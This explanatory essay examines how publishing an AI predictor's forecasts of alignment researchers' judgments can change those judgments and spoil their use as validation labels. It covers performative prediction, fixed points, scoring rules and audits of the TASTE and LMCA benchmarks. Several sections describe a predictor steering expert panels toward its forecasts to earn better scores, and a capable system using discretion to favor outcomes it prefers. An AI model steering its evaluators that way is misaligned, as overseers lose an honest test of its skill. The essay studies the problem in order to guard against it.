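# When forecasts of alignment researchers' judgments change the judgments they predict

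## Why publishing a forecast of expert opinion can spoil its test

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people who supervise them. Experiments can answer some of the field's questions. For others, nobody can look up or measure the answer when a decision depends on it, and the best available evidence is often the judgment of people who have spent years on the problem. Several research groups now train or test AI systems on how well they predict these judgments. A predictor is an AI system that outputs a probability or a score for what experts will judge. Its developers check it against the expert verdict, which is the recorded judgment of one expert or the aggregate judgment of a panel, and treat that verdict as the correct answer.

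Checking a forecast of expert opinion against a survey assumes that the experts reach their verdicts independently of the forecast. A researcher who has read that an AI system expects her colleagues to be fairly optimistic about some safety technique may answer differently than she otherwise would have. The survey then partly measures the effect of the forecast, so a good match between the two is weaker evidence of the system's forecasting ability than it looks.

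### Questions without an answer key

In supervision by debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Researchers can stage debates between current models on questions whose answers they already know. They can't yet directly test whether debate would still lead the judge to true answers if the debaters were far more capable than the judge and argued about problems no human can solve, because such systems don't exist yet. Anyone who plans to supervise such a system by debate has to decide beforehand whether they think it would work.

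In the meantime, researchers have to rely on arguments. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained online workers could evaluate new work in string theory, even if they could listen to AI systems debate it. He thinks human string theorists might be in much the same position with superhuman string theory. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that debate has no good way to combine many pieces of evidence whose errors are correlated. Experienced researchers may disagree about whether these objections are close to decisive or a better protocol will deal with them.

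Carlsmith would call this a conceptual question, as opposed to an empirical one. Empirical alignment research works like ordinary science. When Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models fine-tuned on insecure code also became misaligned in other ways, anyone who doubted the result could fine-tune a model and check. In conceptual research, people think and argue about a question, but they never get an answer they can use to check who was right. Carlsmith's examples outside alignment are philosophy, futurism and some political debate. His examples within alignment include the original proposals for AI debate, attempts to define agency formally, and overall strategies for building advanced AI safely.

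The distinction depends on how people can evaluate the work and has little to do with how hard or abstract the thinking was. Einstein's relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it falls outside Carlsmith's category because other physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions. Timing also matters, because a claim about what AI systems will do in fifteen years can eventually be checked, but too late for the people who need the answer now. Questions can also change category. Carlsmith notes that researchers can now test some hypotheses about deceptive AI systems that were purely theoretical when first proposed.

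More experiments would not remove the need for conceptual judgment, at least for the most capable systems. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers cannot safely test whether an advanced AI system would do serious harm by giving it the chance. They have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and then judge how far the results apply to the advanced system. Reasonable experts may disagree about that judgment even when they agree on every measurement.

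One reason to predict what experts would say is that experts are scarce and slow. A predictor that matched a good panel could screen far more arguments and proposals than the panel could read, and Carlsmith lists this kind of imitation among the ways AI systems could extend human evaluation. Expert judgment is also a natural standard for his purposes, because he requires an automated researcher to work at the level of top human experts, and human experts normally decide what work is at that level.

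Small-scale working examples already exist. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) measures how closely AI models' ratings of arguments match expert ratings, and *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures whether models prefer the same research proposals as experienced safety researchers. Training a model to do this may not require much data. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a mid-sized open model trained on a few hundred expert-rated critiques. On critiques it had not seen, the training closed about half the gap between that model and Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger judge.

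An obvious weakness in the case is that experts on conceptual questions disagree persistently, and sometimes by a lot, so "what experts think" may be a wide spread of opinion with no single view. A predictor's forecast of that spread can still be checked, whereas no one can currently check its views on debate between superhuman systems.

### The Scientist AI proposal

Scientist AI, a plan from the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, is one prominent proposal for an AI system that only predicts. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes training a system to explain what it observes and to attach probabilities to its explanations, without giving it any goal to pursue in the world. The proposed uses are to speed up science, screen the actions of other AI systems, and help people build more capable AI safely. *Safety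 from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal version. A user supplies a statement and some context, and the system estimates the statement's Bayesian posterior, meaning the probability that follows from a fixed set of starting beliefs and all the training data. Training never rewards the system for what its answers cause. Important parts of the plan are unfinished. For example, the 2026 paper gives requirements but no finished algorithm for the step that sorts training text into claims and facts. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio launched in June 2025 to build the system, received 300 million Canadian dollars from the Canadian and German governments in September 2026, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

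A user could ask such a system what alignment researchers would conclude about debate. The design keeps "someone claimed x" apart from "x is true". A survey can check "Most of the surveyed researchers will say that debate stays reliable", because that is a statement about what people will say, but it can't check "Debate stays reliable". Bengio and his co-authors care mainly about the second kind of statement. They want a system that estimates what is true rather than one that imitates what people say. But someone who has to show that the system is any good at conceptual questions needs a label to score it against, and expert verdicts are the label they can get.

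### How a published forecast changes the next survey

Suppose the developers of a predictor plan to survey forty alignment researchers. They will ask each one for the probability that debate stays reliable with superhuman debaters, and they ask the predictor what the average answer will be. It outputs 60%. Suppose also that the researchers, left alone, would have averaged 40%, so the predictor is wrong by 20 percentage points. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

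The developers publish their forecast of 60%. Half of the forty researchers see it and move toward it, so that someone who would have written 40% now writes 50%. The other twenty answer as they would have anyway. A few weeks later, the survey average comes back as 45%, and the developers report an error of 15 points. The error would have been 20 points if they hadn't published the forecast, so it has fallen by a quarter with no change to the predictor. The better score may also lead researchers to take the next forecast more seriously and move further toward it.

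The forty researchers in the example are the validation panel, the group whose verdicts the developers collect to score the predictor. A blind judgment is a verdict that an expert gives without having seen the forecast or been influenced by it in any other way. In the example, the blind judgments averaged 40%. An exposed judgment is a verdict that an expert gives after the forecast has reached them, directly or indirectly. A researcher who never saw the forecast but discussed the question with a colleague who had may therefore count as exposed.

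The weight on the forecast, *w*, is how far an expert moves toward the forecast after seeing it, as a fraction of the distance between her blind judgment and the forecast. If a researcher goes from 40% to 50% when the forecast is 60%, she has moved half the distance, so *w* is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignores the forecast, and a weight of 1 means she adopts it. The exposure share, *e*, is the fraction of the panel that has seen the forecast. In the example, twenty of the forty researchers have seen it, so *e* is also 0.5.

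A forecast can sway even experts who are not gullible. If a predictor has a good record, its forecast is evidence about what well-informed colleagues think, and a sensible person gives that some weight. The forecast may also come with reasons. Scientist AI, as Bengio and his co-authors describe it, could return the intermediate statements behind a probability along with the number, and a researcher might read them and find them convincing. Experts may also be subject to anchoring, the pull of a number they have already seen on their own later estimates, which psychologists have observed even when the number carries no information. The weight on the forecast combines all these effects. Their mixture matters a great deal to someone trying to improve the researchers' opinions, but much less for the test, because a verdict that the forecast changed for good reasons is no more independent of it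 than one it changed for bad reasons.

A meteorologist who announces a 70% chance of rain may change how many people carry umbrellas, but not whether it rains, so publishing the forecast does not spoil its test. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern emphasized that social events differ from natural ones in this way, as *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts. He argued that an economic forecast published with enough authority would change the economic activity it described, and he concluded that economic forecasting with the theory and statistics of his day was impossible.

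A prediction that changes the outcome it predicts is now called a performative prediction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes this as happening whenever a model's prediction concerns people, which seems too broad. In the 1950s, the economists Grunberg and Modigliani, in their answer to Morgenstern, distinguished private predictions from public ones. A forecast about researchers that stays private cannot change what they say.

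Hardt and Mendler-Dünner observe that performativity gives a predictive model two ways to achieve low error. The model can fit the world as it is, which they call learning, or the world can shift toward something the model fits better, which they call steering. In the debate example, the whole drop in error from 20 points to 15 came from steering, but an evaluator who saw only the forecast and the survey average could not have distinguished it from learning.

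A predictor can steer judgments in this sense without intending to, which limits how much the Scientist AI design can help. The 2025 paper on the design lists self-fulfilling predictions as a risk, with election forecasts as the example, and suggests that the system could make its predictions as if it did not exist or had no effect on the world. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues adds that the consequences of a published prediction must never feed back into the training run that produced it. These measures are meant to keep the system from learning to manipulate people. But a researcher can still read an honest forecast and change her mind, which can spoil the forecast's test even if the predictor has no stake in the result. The 2026 design also allows developers to add new observations to the data for a later training run, and those could include judgments that the earlier forecast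 changed.

A forecast can also push judgments away from itself. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a traffic service that predicts an empty road, which drivers then switch to and fill. Researchers might react against a forecast because they distrust the system, or because the forecast prompts them to look harder for objections. If the researcher with a blind judgment of 40% sees the forecast of 60% and answers 35%, her weight on the forecast is −0.25, and the predictor looks less accurate than it is. If some panel members move toward the forecast and others move away, their shifts may cancel in the average, leaving the headline score about right even though many individual verdicts have changed.

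### Matching the experts and being right

Whether a predictor matches the experts is a separate question from whether the experts are right. The two are easy to confuse, partly because people consult experts in the hope that experts will be right more often than anyone else.

Bowkis and colleagues give an example from physics. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves. In 1880, a system that gave a high probability that a panel of leading physicists would affirm the aether would have scored extremely well, even on blind judgments, although the physicists were wrong. A system that forecast a low probability for the same panel would have scored terribly. Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 eventually forced physicists to give up the aether. Bowkis and colleagues worry that alignment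 may not get such a correction in time, since developers could rely on a mistaken consensus and deploy a misaligned system before anything exposed the mistake.

Keeping the panel blind to the forecasts therefore lets an evaluator test only whether the predictor's forecasts match what the experts think. It doesn't correct mistakes the experts share, and a predictor trained on their verdicts would tend to learn those mistakes too.

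A published forecast can improve researchers' opinions and still make the survey a worse test of the predictor. Suppose that 60% was the better estimate in the debate example, and that the twenty researchers who saw the forecast moved toward it because they found its reasoning sound. An evaluator who sees an average of 45% cannot tell this case from one in which the forecast was badly wrong and the same researchers moved toward it anyway.

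## Choosing which expert judgment the forecast should match

In the debate example, the forecast of 60% missed by 20 points if the developers meant it to match the blind average of 40%, and by 15 if they meant it to match the survey result of 45%. Before they collect any verdicts, they should decide whether to forecast the researchers' blind judgment, their exposed judgment, or the judgment they would reach after long reflection.

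Testing whether the predictor can work out what researchers think requires the blind judgment. A funder who wants to know what the field will say next month, after everyone has read about the forecast, needs the exposed judgment. A developer deciding whether to rely on debate would probably prefer the reflective judgment, since an opinion that has survived years of argument seems more likely to be right than a quick survey answer.

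Nobody can collect the reflective judgment in time to use it as a label. There may also be more than one such judgment, because the researchers' conclusions could depend on what they read, in what order, and whether the reading included the predictor's own forecasts. An evaluator can collect a modest version by giving the panel a week with the best papers on both sides and then asking again. Giving researchers time to reflect is separate from showing them the forecast, so the evaluator must still choose whether the panel sees it during that week.

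### What the forecast does to the data

Developers usually assume that a model's future data will come from the same source as its training data. The 2020 paper that named performative prediction, by Juan Perdomo and three co-authors, replaced this assumption with a *distribution map*, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that people will produce once someone deploys a model with parameters θ. Here the model is the predictor and the data are the panel's verdicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys the work that followed the 2020 paper.

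For one question with a single numerical answer, the map reduces to a function *f*, where *f*(*p*) is the average verdict after the developers publish the forecast *p*. In the debate example, *f*(60%) is 45%. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) also includes the reaction to no answer at all, *f*(∅), which is 40% in the example. This is the blind judgment or close to it, since researchers who hear that a system declined to answer might infer something from that. The blind target therefore stays the same whatever the developers publish, while the exposed target can change with every forecast.

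Kehrenberg and colleagues describe two standards for a model whose deployment changes the data it predicts. Write Risk(θ, D(θ′)) for the average loss of model θ on the data that people produce after someone deploys model θ′. A model θ\* is *performatively stable* if it minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ\*)) over all models θ, so no other model has a lower average loss on the data produced after deploying θ\*. A model is *performatively optimal* if it minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ)), where each model is evaluated on the data that its own deployment would produce.

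A developer can check stability with data from one deployment by looking for another model that fits the data better. Checking optimality is much harder because it requires knowing how people would have reacted to models that nobody deployed. In general, neither property implies the other.

Neither definition includes *f*(∅), because both concern performance after deployment. That makes sense for a navigation service, whose users want a travel time that will still be right once other drivers have seen it. But for a validation panel, a predictor can meet either definition and still be wrong about what the researchers thought before they saw a forecast.

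Retraining fixes this only if the researchers start afresh each time. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, the standard framework has no memory, so people react to each model as though it were the first. In the debate example, half the panel moves halfway toward the published forecast, so the average moves a quarter of the way from 40% toward it. If the developers next publish the survey result of 45%, the new survey gives about 41%, and further rounds approach the blind judgment of 40%. Suppose instead that all forty researchers see the forecast of 60%, move halfway toward it, to 50%, and keep that opinion. The developers publish 50% next time, and the survey returns 50%. The predictor looks perfect, but the blind judgment was 40%, and surveying the same people again won't recover it.

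### Forecasts that stay correct after publication

A fixed point is a forecast that is still correct after people react to it, so that *p* = *f*(*p*). Bengio and colleagues build this condition into the 2026 design for Scientist AI, using notation from causal inference. Q(y | x) is the trained predictor's probability for the statement y in the context x. Q̃ is the output the whole system releases, which may differ from Q because other software decides what to release. do(Q̃ = q) means that someone sets the released output to q.

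The "do" separates causing an output from learning about one. If a researcher learned that a well-informed system had chosen to release 70%, she might infer that it had found a strong argument for debate, which would be news about the past. If someone sets the output to 70% by hand, that reveals nothing about the past and can only affect what happens next. The design accordingly requires that adding do(Q̃ = q) to a query change the predictor's probabilities only for future events. A released forecast is then consistent if

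q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃ = q)).

The right-hand side is the predictor's probability for y if the system releases q, and the condition requires this probability to equal q. The design also has a "noprediction" output for releasing nothing. An evaluator could express the blind target in the same notation by setting Q̃ to "noprediction".

The condition may have several solutions. Suppose the forty researchers now face a yes-or-no question, whether debate will stay reliable with superhuman debaters, and y is the statement that a researcher picked at random will answer yes. The predictor's probability for y is then a forecast of the share of the panel who will say yes. If the published forecast is below 60%, or there is no forecast, 40% of them say yes. If it is 60% or higher, 70% say yes, perhaps because some researchers go along with anything that looks like a clear majority. (These numbers are invented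 too.)

If the developers publish 40%, sixteen of the forty researchers say yes, and if they publish 70%, twenty-eight do. The forecast is exactly right in both cases, so both numbers satisfy the consistency condition, but only 40% is the blind judgment. An evaluator who sees a forecast of 70% and a survey result of 70% can't tell from those two numbers that the forecast was 30 points above the blind judgment.

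The threshold makes this example rather extreme. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues) recalls two standard theorems about fixed points. If *f* is continuous, it has at least one. If, in addition, the outcome never changes by more than a fixed fraction, less than 1, of the change in the forecast, it has exactly one. So a continuous *f* can have several fixed points only if some change in the forecast moves the outcome by at least as much. In the paper's example, a newspaper's AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly on the basis of the prediction. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points in that example. Alignment researchers probably react less strongly to forecasts than frightened depositors do, though this would have to be tested.

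Even when there is only one fixed point, it can differ from the blind judgment. On the question that asks for a probability, for example, half the researchers might say 20% and ignore forecasts, while the other half would say 60% but move halfway toward any forecast they see. The blind average is 40%. The only fixed point is about 33%, because at that forecast the second group drops to about 47% and the first group stays at 20%. It is lower than the blind average because it gives more weight to the researchers who ignore forecasts. A predictor that aimed for consistency would therefore publish 33%, and the survey result would match, but the forecast would be 7 points below the blind average.

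There may also be no fixed point. If the researchers in the yes-or-no example reacted against the forecast, so that 70% said yes after a forecast below 60% and 40% said yes otherwise, every forecast would be wrong. *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, 2026) gives the example of a pandemic in which a forecast of few infections leads to no lockdown and so to many infections, while a forecast of many infections leads to a lockdown and so to few. In such cases, Bengio and colleagues let the system release a forecast that is approximately as close to consistent as possible.

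### Why an honest scoring rule can reward steering

A *proper scoring rule* grades probabilities so that a forecaster expects the best score by reporting what she believes. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score, a common example, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. Honest reporting is guaranteed to give the best expected score only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

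The yes-or-no example shows what happens without that assumption. The table gives the Brier score, averaged over the forty answers, for four forecasts the developers might publish.

| Published forecast | Share who then say yes | Error after publication | Error against the blind 40% | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 0 points | 0 points | 0.24 |
| 50% | 40% | 10 points | 10 points | 0.25 |
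| 60% | 70% | 10 points | 20 points | 0.22 |
| 70% | 70% | 0 points | 30 points | 0.21 |

The forecast of 70% gets the best score, although it is the furthest from the blind judgment, because the Brier score penalizes disagreement among the people answering as well as error. A panel that splits 70 to 30 is easier to predict person by person than one that splits 40 to 60, so a forecaster gains by making the panel more one-sided. In the third row, a forecast of 60% is wrong by 10 points after publication but still beats the forecast of 40%, which is exactly right.

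The best-scoring forecast can be inaccurate even when the panel's response has no sharp threshold. Suppose the share who say yes starts at 40% and moves a quarter of the way toward the forecast. Then 40% is the only fixed point, meaning the only forecast that is still correct after the panel sees it. But the best-scoring forecast is 35%. About 39% of the panel say yes after seeing it, so it is wrong by nearly 4 points, but its expected score is slightly better than that of an honest 40% because the panel has become slightly more one-sided. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule there are cases where the only fixed point doesn't get the best score. Under fairly mild assumptions about how people react, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point. In their simulations of a toy setting with a quadratic score, which is equivalent to the Brier score,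 errors above 5 to 10% were common.

They also found a partial solution for questions with two possible answers. If there is a known limit on how strongly people react to the forecast, they can construct a scoring rule that makes the error of the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily small. They prove that no such construction exists for three or more answers. Many alignment questions have more than two, for example when researchers rate a proposal on a five-point scale and the predictor forecasts the distribution of ratings.

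All this matters only if something selects forecasts by their score. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists ways this could happen unintentionally. A model might search over possible predictions for the one with the highest expected score, or developers might keep whichever models do best in competition. Developers can easily do the second by accident when evaluating a predictor. If a team publishes forecasts from five versions of its predictor, surveys the researchers afterwards, and keeps the version with the best score, it has selected partly for steering the researchers' answers, even if none of the versions was optimizing for that. Bengio and colleagues explicitly rule out choosing between versions by their error after deployment, so a team following their design could not use surveys taken after publication to pick a version.

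### What calibration on exposed verdicts can show

A long record of forecasts might help where a single survey doesn't. A predictor is *calibrated* if events it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. An evaluator might reason that if a predictor is well calibrated over hundreds of published forecasts, its forecasts must draw on some information about the experts.

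Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives strong grounds for doubt. He proves that an efficient procedure can achieve calibration however people react to the forecasts, provided there are enough rounds in which forecasts are published and outcomes observed. The procedure adjusts its forecasts based on its own record, and for plain calibration it requires no information about the question or the people answering it. He also considers *multicalibration*, a stricter standard that requires forecasts to be right on average within many subgroups of cases as well.

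Calibration is a weak sign of skill even when forecasts don't affect outcomes. Someone who forecasts the yearly average chance of rain every day is calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone pick a dry day. Evaluators normally check for this by comparing the forecaster's errors with those of rivals. When forecasts affect outcomes, that comparison can also fail to reveal a lack of skill. Perdomo shows that, for yes-or-no outcomes, a suitably multicalibrated predictor is also performatively stable, so it does at least as well as the rivals in the comparison group on the data its own forecasts produced.

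In his most extreme example, people follow the forecast almost completely. If the forecast is 50% or lower, the true probability ends up one percentage point above it, and if the forecast is higher, one point below. A predictor that switches at random between 50% and slightly more than 50% can be as close to calibrated as one likes. Its average squared error is about 0.25, the same as for forecasting 50% on a coin toss, and no predictor could do appreciably worse. A predictor that always predicts 0% would make the event almost never happen, and its average squared error would be only 0.01.

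Perdomo takes this to show that good social prediction has to influence the outcomes it predicts. That is reasonable for a school district that predicts which pupils will drop out so that it can help them, but it would be a bad conclusion to apply to a validation panel. If researchers followed forecasts as closely as the people in his example, a predictor that always predicted 0% would produce a nearly unanimous panel and earn a nearly perfect score, even though its forecasts contained no information about what the researchers had thought beforehand.

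### Remedies for a forecast that has to be public

Sometimes the developers have to publish their forecasts, perhaps because other people want to use them. Researchers have proposed several partial solutions to the problems that publishing causes.

Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between fixed points to explicit rules that humans write and audit in advance, in the software around the predictor. According to Heitzig, the criteria they suggest include calibration, how closely a forecast meets the consistency condition, and a preference for the candidate with the lower predicted probability of harm. The first two don't distinguish 40% from 70% in the yes-or-no example, because both forecasts come out exactly right. The third might favor 40%, if overconfidence in debate is the greater danger. That may well be the responsible choice, but it is based on what would be safe for researchers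 to believe, and the same criterion would favor 40% even if the blind share had been 70%.

Heitzig objects to leaving the system any choice, since a capable system might learn to use it to favor outcomes it prefers. He would have the system report a set of probabilities containing every probability that could result if readers took some part of the set as the answer, and nothing else. The system reports the smallest such set, which always exists and always contains *f*(∅). If the reaction is smooth and increasing, and readers react to a range no more extremely than to the single values in it, then the smallest interval of this kind runs from *f*(∅) to the fixed point that someone would reach by starting at *f*(∅) and asking repeatedly.

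In the yes-or-no example, this rule gives the single value 40%, which is also the blind judgment, since the researchers say 40% without a forecast and still say 40% after seeing that number. Heitzig also offers a variant that treats all fixed points alike, and it would report the interval from 40% to 70%. That interval reflects what publication could do, but it is an easy test to pass, because any survey result from 40% to 70% would count as a success. Both versions require knowing in advance how researchers would react to answers that nobody has shown them.

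Boeken's remedy is to forecast conditionally. Climate scientists do something similar when they forecast temperatures under several emission scenarios, since their forecasts affect temperatures only through emissions. Boeken proves that, under some assumptions about the causal structure, correct conditional forecasts are guaranteed to exist if and only if the conditions capture every route by which the forecast affects the outcome. For the panel, the predictor might forecast that 40% will answer yes if they have heard of no forecast of 60% or more, and 70% if they have heard of one. This has the advantage of including the blind judgment as one branch, but it requires the evaluator to know what each researcher has heard, including from colleagues.

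Even then, scoring remains a problem. Boeken shows that ordinary proper scoring rules can still reward a wrong conditional forecast if it leads people toward the condition under which the outcome is easier to predict. He suggests subtracting the score that a perfect forecast would have received under the same condition. In the table, this would give 40% and 70% a score of zero and the other two forecasts a penalty of 0.01. The predictor would no longer gain by making the panel more one-sided, but the score would not favor 40% over 70%. A survey can also test a conditional forecast only if its condition occurs. If every researcher has heard of the high forecast, the survey can't test the claim about what they would have said otherwise.

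Hudson proposes scoring each of two or more predictors by its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. If they all have the same information, none gains by making the outcome easier to predict, because that raises the others' accuracy just as much. He proves this for a decision-maker who reads conditional forecasts and then chooses an action. In a toy environment with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes, training on this kind of score prevented manipulation and removed it from models that had already learned it. He has not yet extended the proof to predictors with different information.

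Joint scoring removes the incentive to steer the panel only if the forecasts are conditional. Suppose two predictors publish plain forecasts of 40% and 60%, and the panel reacts to the higher one, so that 70% say yes. The first predictor is off by 30 points and the second by 10, so the second scores better by steering the panel away from its rival's forecast. If both had published the conditional forecast above, neither would have gained from the shift. Even when joint scoring works perfectly, an honest forecast can still influence the people who read it.

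### When exposed verdicts become training data

Bengio and colleagues' design would presumably allow the results of an exposed survey into a later training run as observations. It would store each answer as a record that a named person said something, with its source, venue and date. The paper's description of these records does not mention whether the person had seen a forecast, so the next predictor might learn exposed verdicts as if they were blind ones. This is an inference from the design's rules, as the paper does not discuss such surveys.

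A good enough predictor might correct for this problem without extra records. The framework allows an earlier forecast to cause later observations, and the data could show when the developers published it. But the predictor would still have to infer which researchers had read the forecast and how much it had changed their judgments. Recording with each answer whether the researcher had seen the forecast would be much easier. These records would also provide examples of how researchers react to forecasts, which the predictor needs anyway for its do(Q̃ = q) queries.

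### The case for preferring the exposed judgment

Some proposals for safe predictors tell the system to answer as if nobody would read the answer. Heitzig thinks this assumption is false because a person who asks a question is going to read the answer. People consult a predictor because they want the answer to influence them, and a forecast that ignores this influence may be wrong about what will happen.

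He is right about the founder in his example, who asks how likely her startup is to succeed and whose investors will also see the answer. A validation test is different because the evaluator can read the forecast without showing it to the panel. The researchers then reach their verdicts without seeing the forecast, and the evaluator can use those verdicts to check whether it correctly predicted what they would conclude without it.

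A more troubling objection is that the researchers who changed their judgments after seeing the forecast may have learned something. If the forecast came with an argument they had missed, their later judgment is better informed, and it seems perverse to prefer the earlier one. Scientists don't normally ask their colleagues to judge a claim without reading the case for it. Whether seeing a forecast improves expert judgment is an empirical question, but suppose for the sake of argument that it does.

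The exposed judgment would then be the better guide to whether debate works, but it would still be a poor test of the predictor. Suppose a developer has a forecast of 70% and a panel verdict of 70%, and wants to know how much to trust that number. If the panel was blind, the two sources reached 70% without one influencing the other. If the panel moved to 70% because of the forecast, treating the two as separate evidence counts the predictor's reasoning twice. If the panel would have adopted any forecast at all, agreement was certain whether the predictor was skilled or guessing, so it should not raise anyone's confidence in the predictor.

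The researchers and the predictor can know the same things and still be independent in this sense. Both may have read every paper about debate, and a good predictor should work out what researchers will conclude from those papers. The test becomes invalid only when the researchers reason partly from the predictor's own output.

The objection is still partly right. Real researchers don't adopt every forecast, and if they would have rejected a bad one, their acceptance of this one is evidence that the predictor's reasons stand up to expert criticism, much as a referee's approval is evidence for a paper. But giving reasons that stand up to criticism is a different skill from forecasting what researchers would have concluded on their own. The evaluator would also have to know that the panel rejects bad forecasts, including those with fluent arguments, and agreement with a single forecast can't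 establish that.

The objection may also grow stronger with time. If researchers come to consult predictors routinely, predictors will have influenced almost everyone's opinions on these questions, and a forecast of the blind judgment will be a poor guide to what the field believes. Developers would then have good reason to forecast the exposed judgment for everyday use. They would still need blind judgments to check whether the predictor's influence is warranted, and collecting them would take some effort.

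## Tracing how forecasts reach ratings, surveys and papers

A forecast can reach a panel without being published. A rater might look at a model's score for a proposal before settling on her own, ask a chatbot to assess the proposal, or read a paper whose author had consulted one. If an evaluator later scores that model against her verdict, the model's output was in effect a forecast of it. Anyone who claims that a panel was blind has to check each way a model's output could have reached it. They also have to check whether the model was trained on the panel's verdicts, because then its output isn't a forecast of them.

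Two research teams have described their tests of models against experts in enough detail to try such an audit. Neither description shows that forecasts contaminated the experts' verdicts, but in one test the main expert compared her ratings with the models' ratings and could then change hers.

### TASTE

TASTE, which Baig and colleagues released in August 2026, tests whether a model can tell which of two research proposals an experienced safety researcher preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals for each question, having derived the questions mostly from 93 human proposals for a research fellowship at Anthropic. Model graders cut these to 20 per question, and a model agent, with some human feedback, picked three for each of 45 questions, for a total of 135.

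Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety rated the proposals. For each set of three, four researchers independently scored every proposal from 1 to 5 and noted how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their scores. In the first scores, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance, so Baig and colleagues built the test from the clearest cases. They kept a pair of proposals if one researcher, after the discussion, was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart. That left 166 pairs, which they cut to 92 so that no proposal appeared more than ten times.

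Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best of the nineteen models Baig and colleagues tested, picking the preferred proposal 60% of the time. The experts' figure is 77%, and how they calculated it matters for an audit. Researchers who have just discussed a proposal tend to agree with their partner, so Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preference with scores from the other pair of researchers, who had not taken part in the conversation. When the two proposals came from different questions, often no single outsider had scored both, so they drew one outsider's score for each and compared those. Leaving out ties, the outsiders favored the same proposal as the researcher in 77% of comparisons, across 85 of the 92 proposal pairs. That figure could have been anywhere from 70% to 82% depending on which proposal pairs they dropped to enforce the limit of ten, and it is about 70% on the 52 that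 remain without the four most frequent proposals.

Comparing with outsiders would also help to detect a forecast that reached only one pair. If a researcher told her partner a model's forecast for a proposal, both might shift their judgments toward it, and the other pair would probably agree with them less often. But if all four researchers had consulted the same model, both pairs would have shifted in the same direction, and the 77% would have risen along with the model's score. High agreement among experts is therefore no evidence that they were blind to the forecasts.

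Baig and colleagues don't report showing the raters any model's preference, and some evidence suggests that models had little influence. The raters worked between March and June 2026, and seven of the nineteen models came out in July, too late for raters to have consulted them through any public service. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, during the last weeks of rating. The models' poor scores are stronger evidence than the dates. If the raters had mostly copied one of the models, that model should have scored far above chance, but Baig and colleagues judged only Fable 5 to be above chance, and only narrowly.

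Low scores don't rule out the opposite reaction, in which raters shift their judgments away from what they think a model would say. Baig and colleagues told raters in the instructions that frontier models were bad at telling typical model output from an experienced mentor's ideas, and that raters should aim to show better taste than the models. A rater who followed this advice might have given lower scores to ideas she guessed a model would like. There is no evidence that anyone did this, and the advice may only have made people read more carefully.

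The printed instructions contain no rule on whether raters could consult a model. Baig and colleagues recorded and transcribed the discussions, and used Fable 5 to sort 129 disagreements by cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 23%, the two had different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalize. Someone could search the same transcripts for mentions of a model's opinion. The solo ratings would need a separate record, such as a note with each set of scores on whether the rater had used a model and for what.

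An auditor should look most closely at the people who supplied the most labels. Six of the ten researchers supplied all 92 labels between them, and one of those six supplied 38. If a forecast had reached only her, 10% of the researchers but 41% of the labels would have been exposed, and the share of labels matters more for the test.

Models also influenced which proposals the raters saw. This can affect the score, but it isn't exposure because it changes the questions rather than the answers. Opus 4.6 had graded all the surviving proposals highly, so they may be ones that it and related models find hard to tell apart. Models might do better on a random sample. Opus 4.6 scored 45% on TASTE, which fits this explanation, but with 92 pairs that score is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

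### LMCA and the Conceptual Reasoning Index

LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. The rest comes from a test of whether a model's stated beliefs are logically consistent and from multiple-choice questions on decision theory with known answers. A leak into the expert ratings would therefore mainly affect the LMCA part. Each LMCA item pairs a text that takes a position with a critique of it. An expert rates the critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales, including how central the attacked claims are, how far the critique refutes them, and how good the critique is overall. By August 2026, Cooper and colleagues had 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, and one researcher, Emery Cooper, had rated all but 16 of the critiques.

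*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team rated critiques when it had 951 of them. Raters gave their first ratings without seeing anyone else's. If two experts then disagreed widely, they discussed it, and either could add a new rating with a comment explaining why. The team always kept the original. Cooper also rechecked the ratings on which she disagreed most with the strongest model raters. Any rating she revised after that comparison was exposed to the model's judgment, even if the revision was correct.

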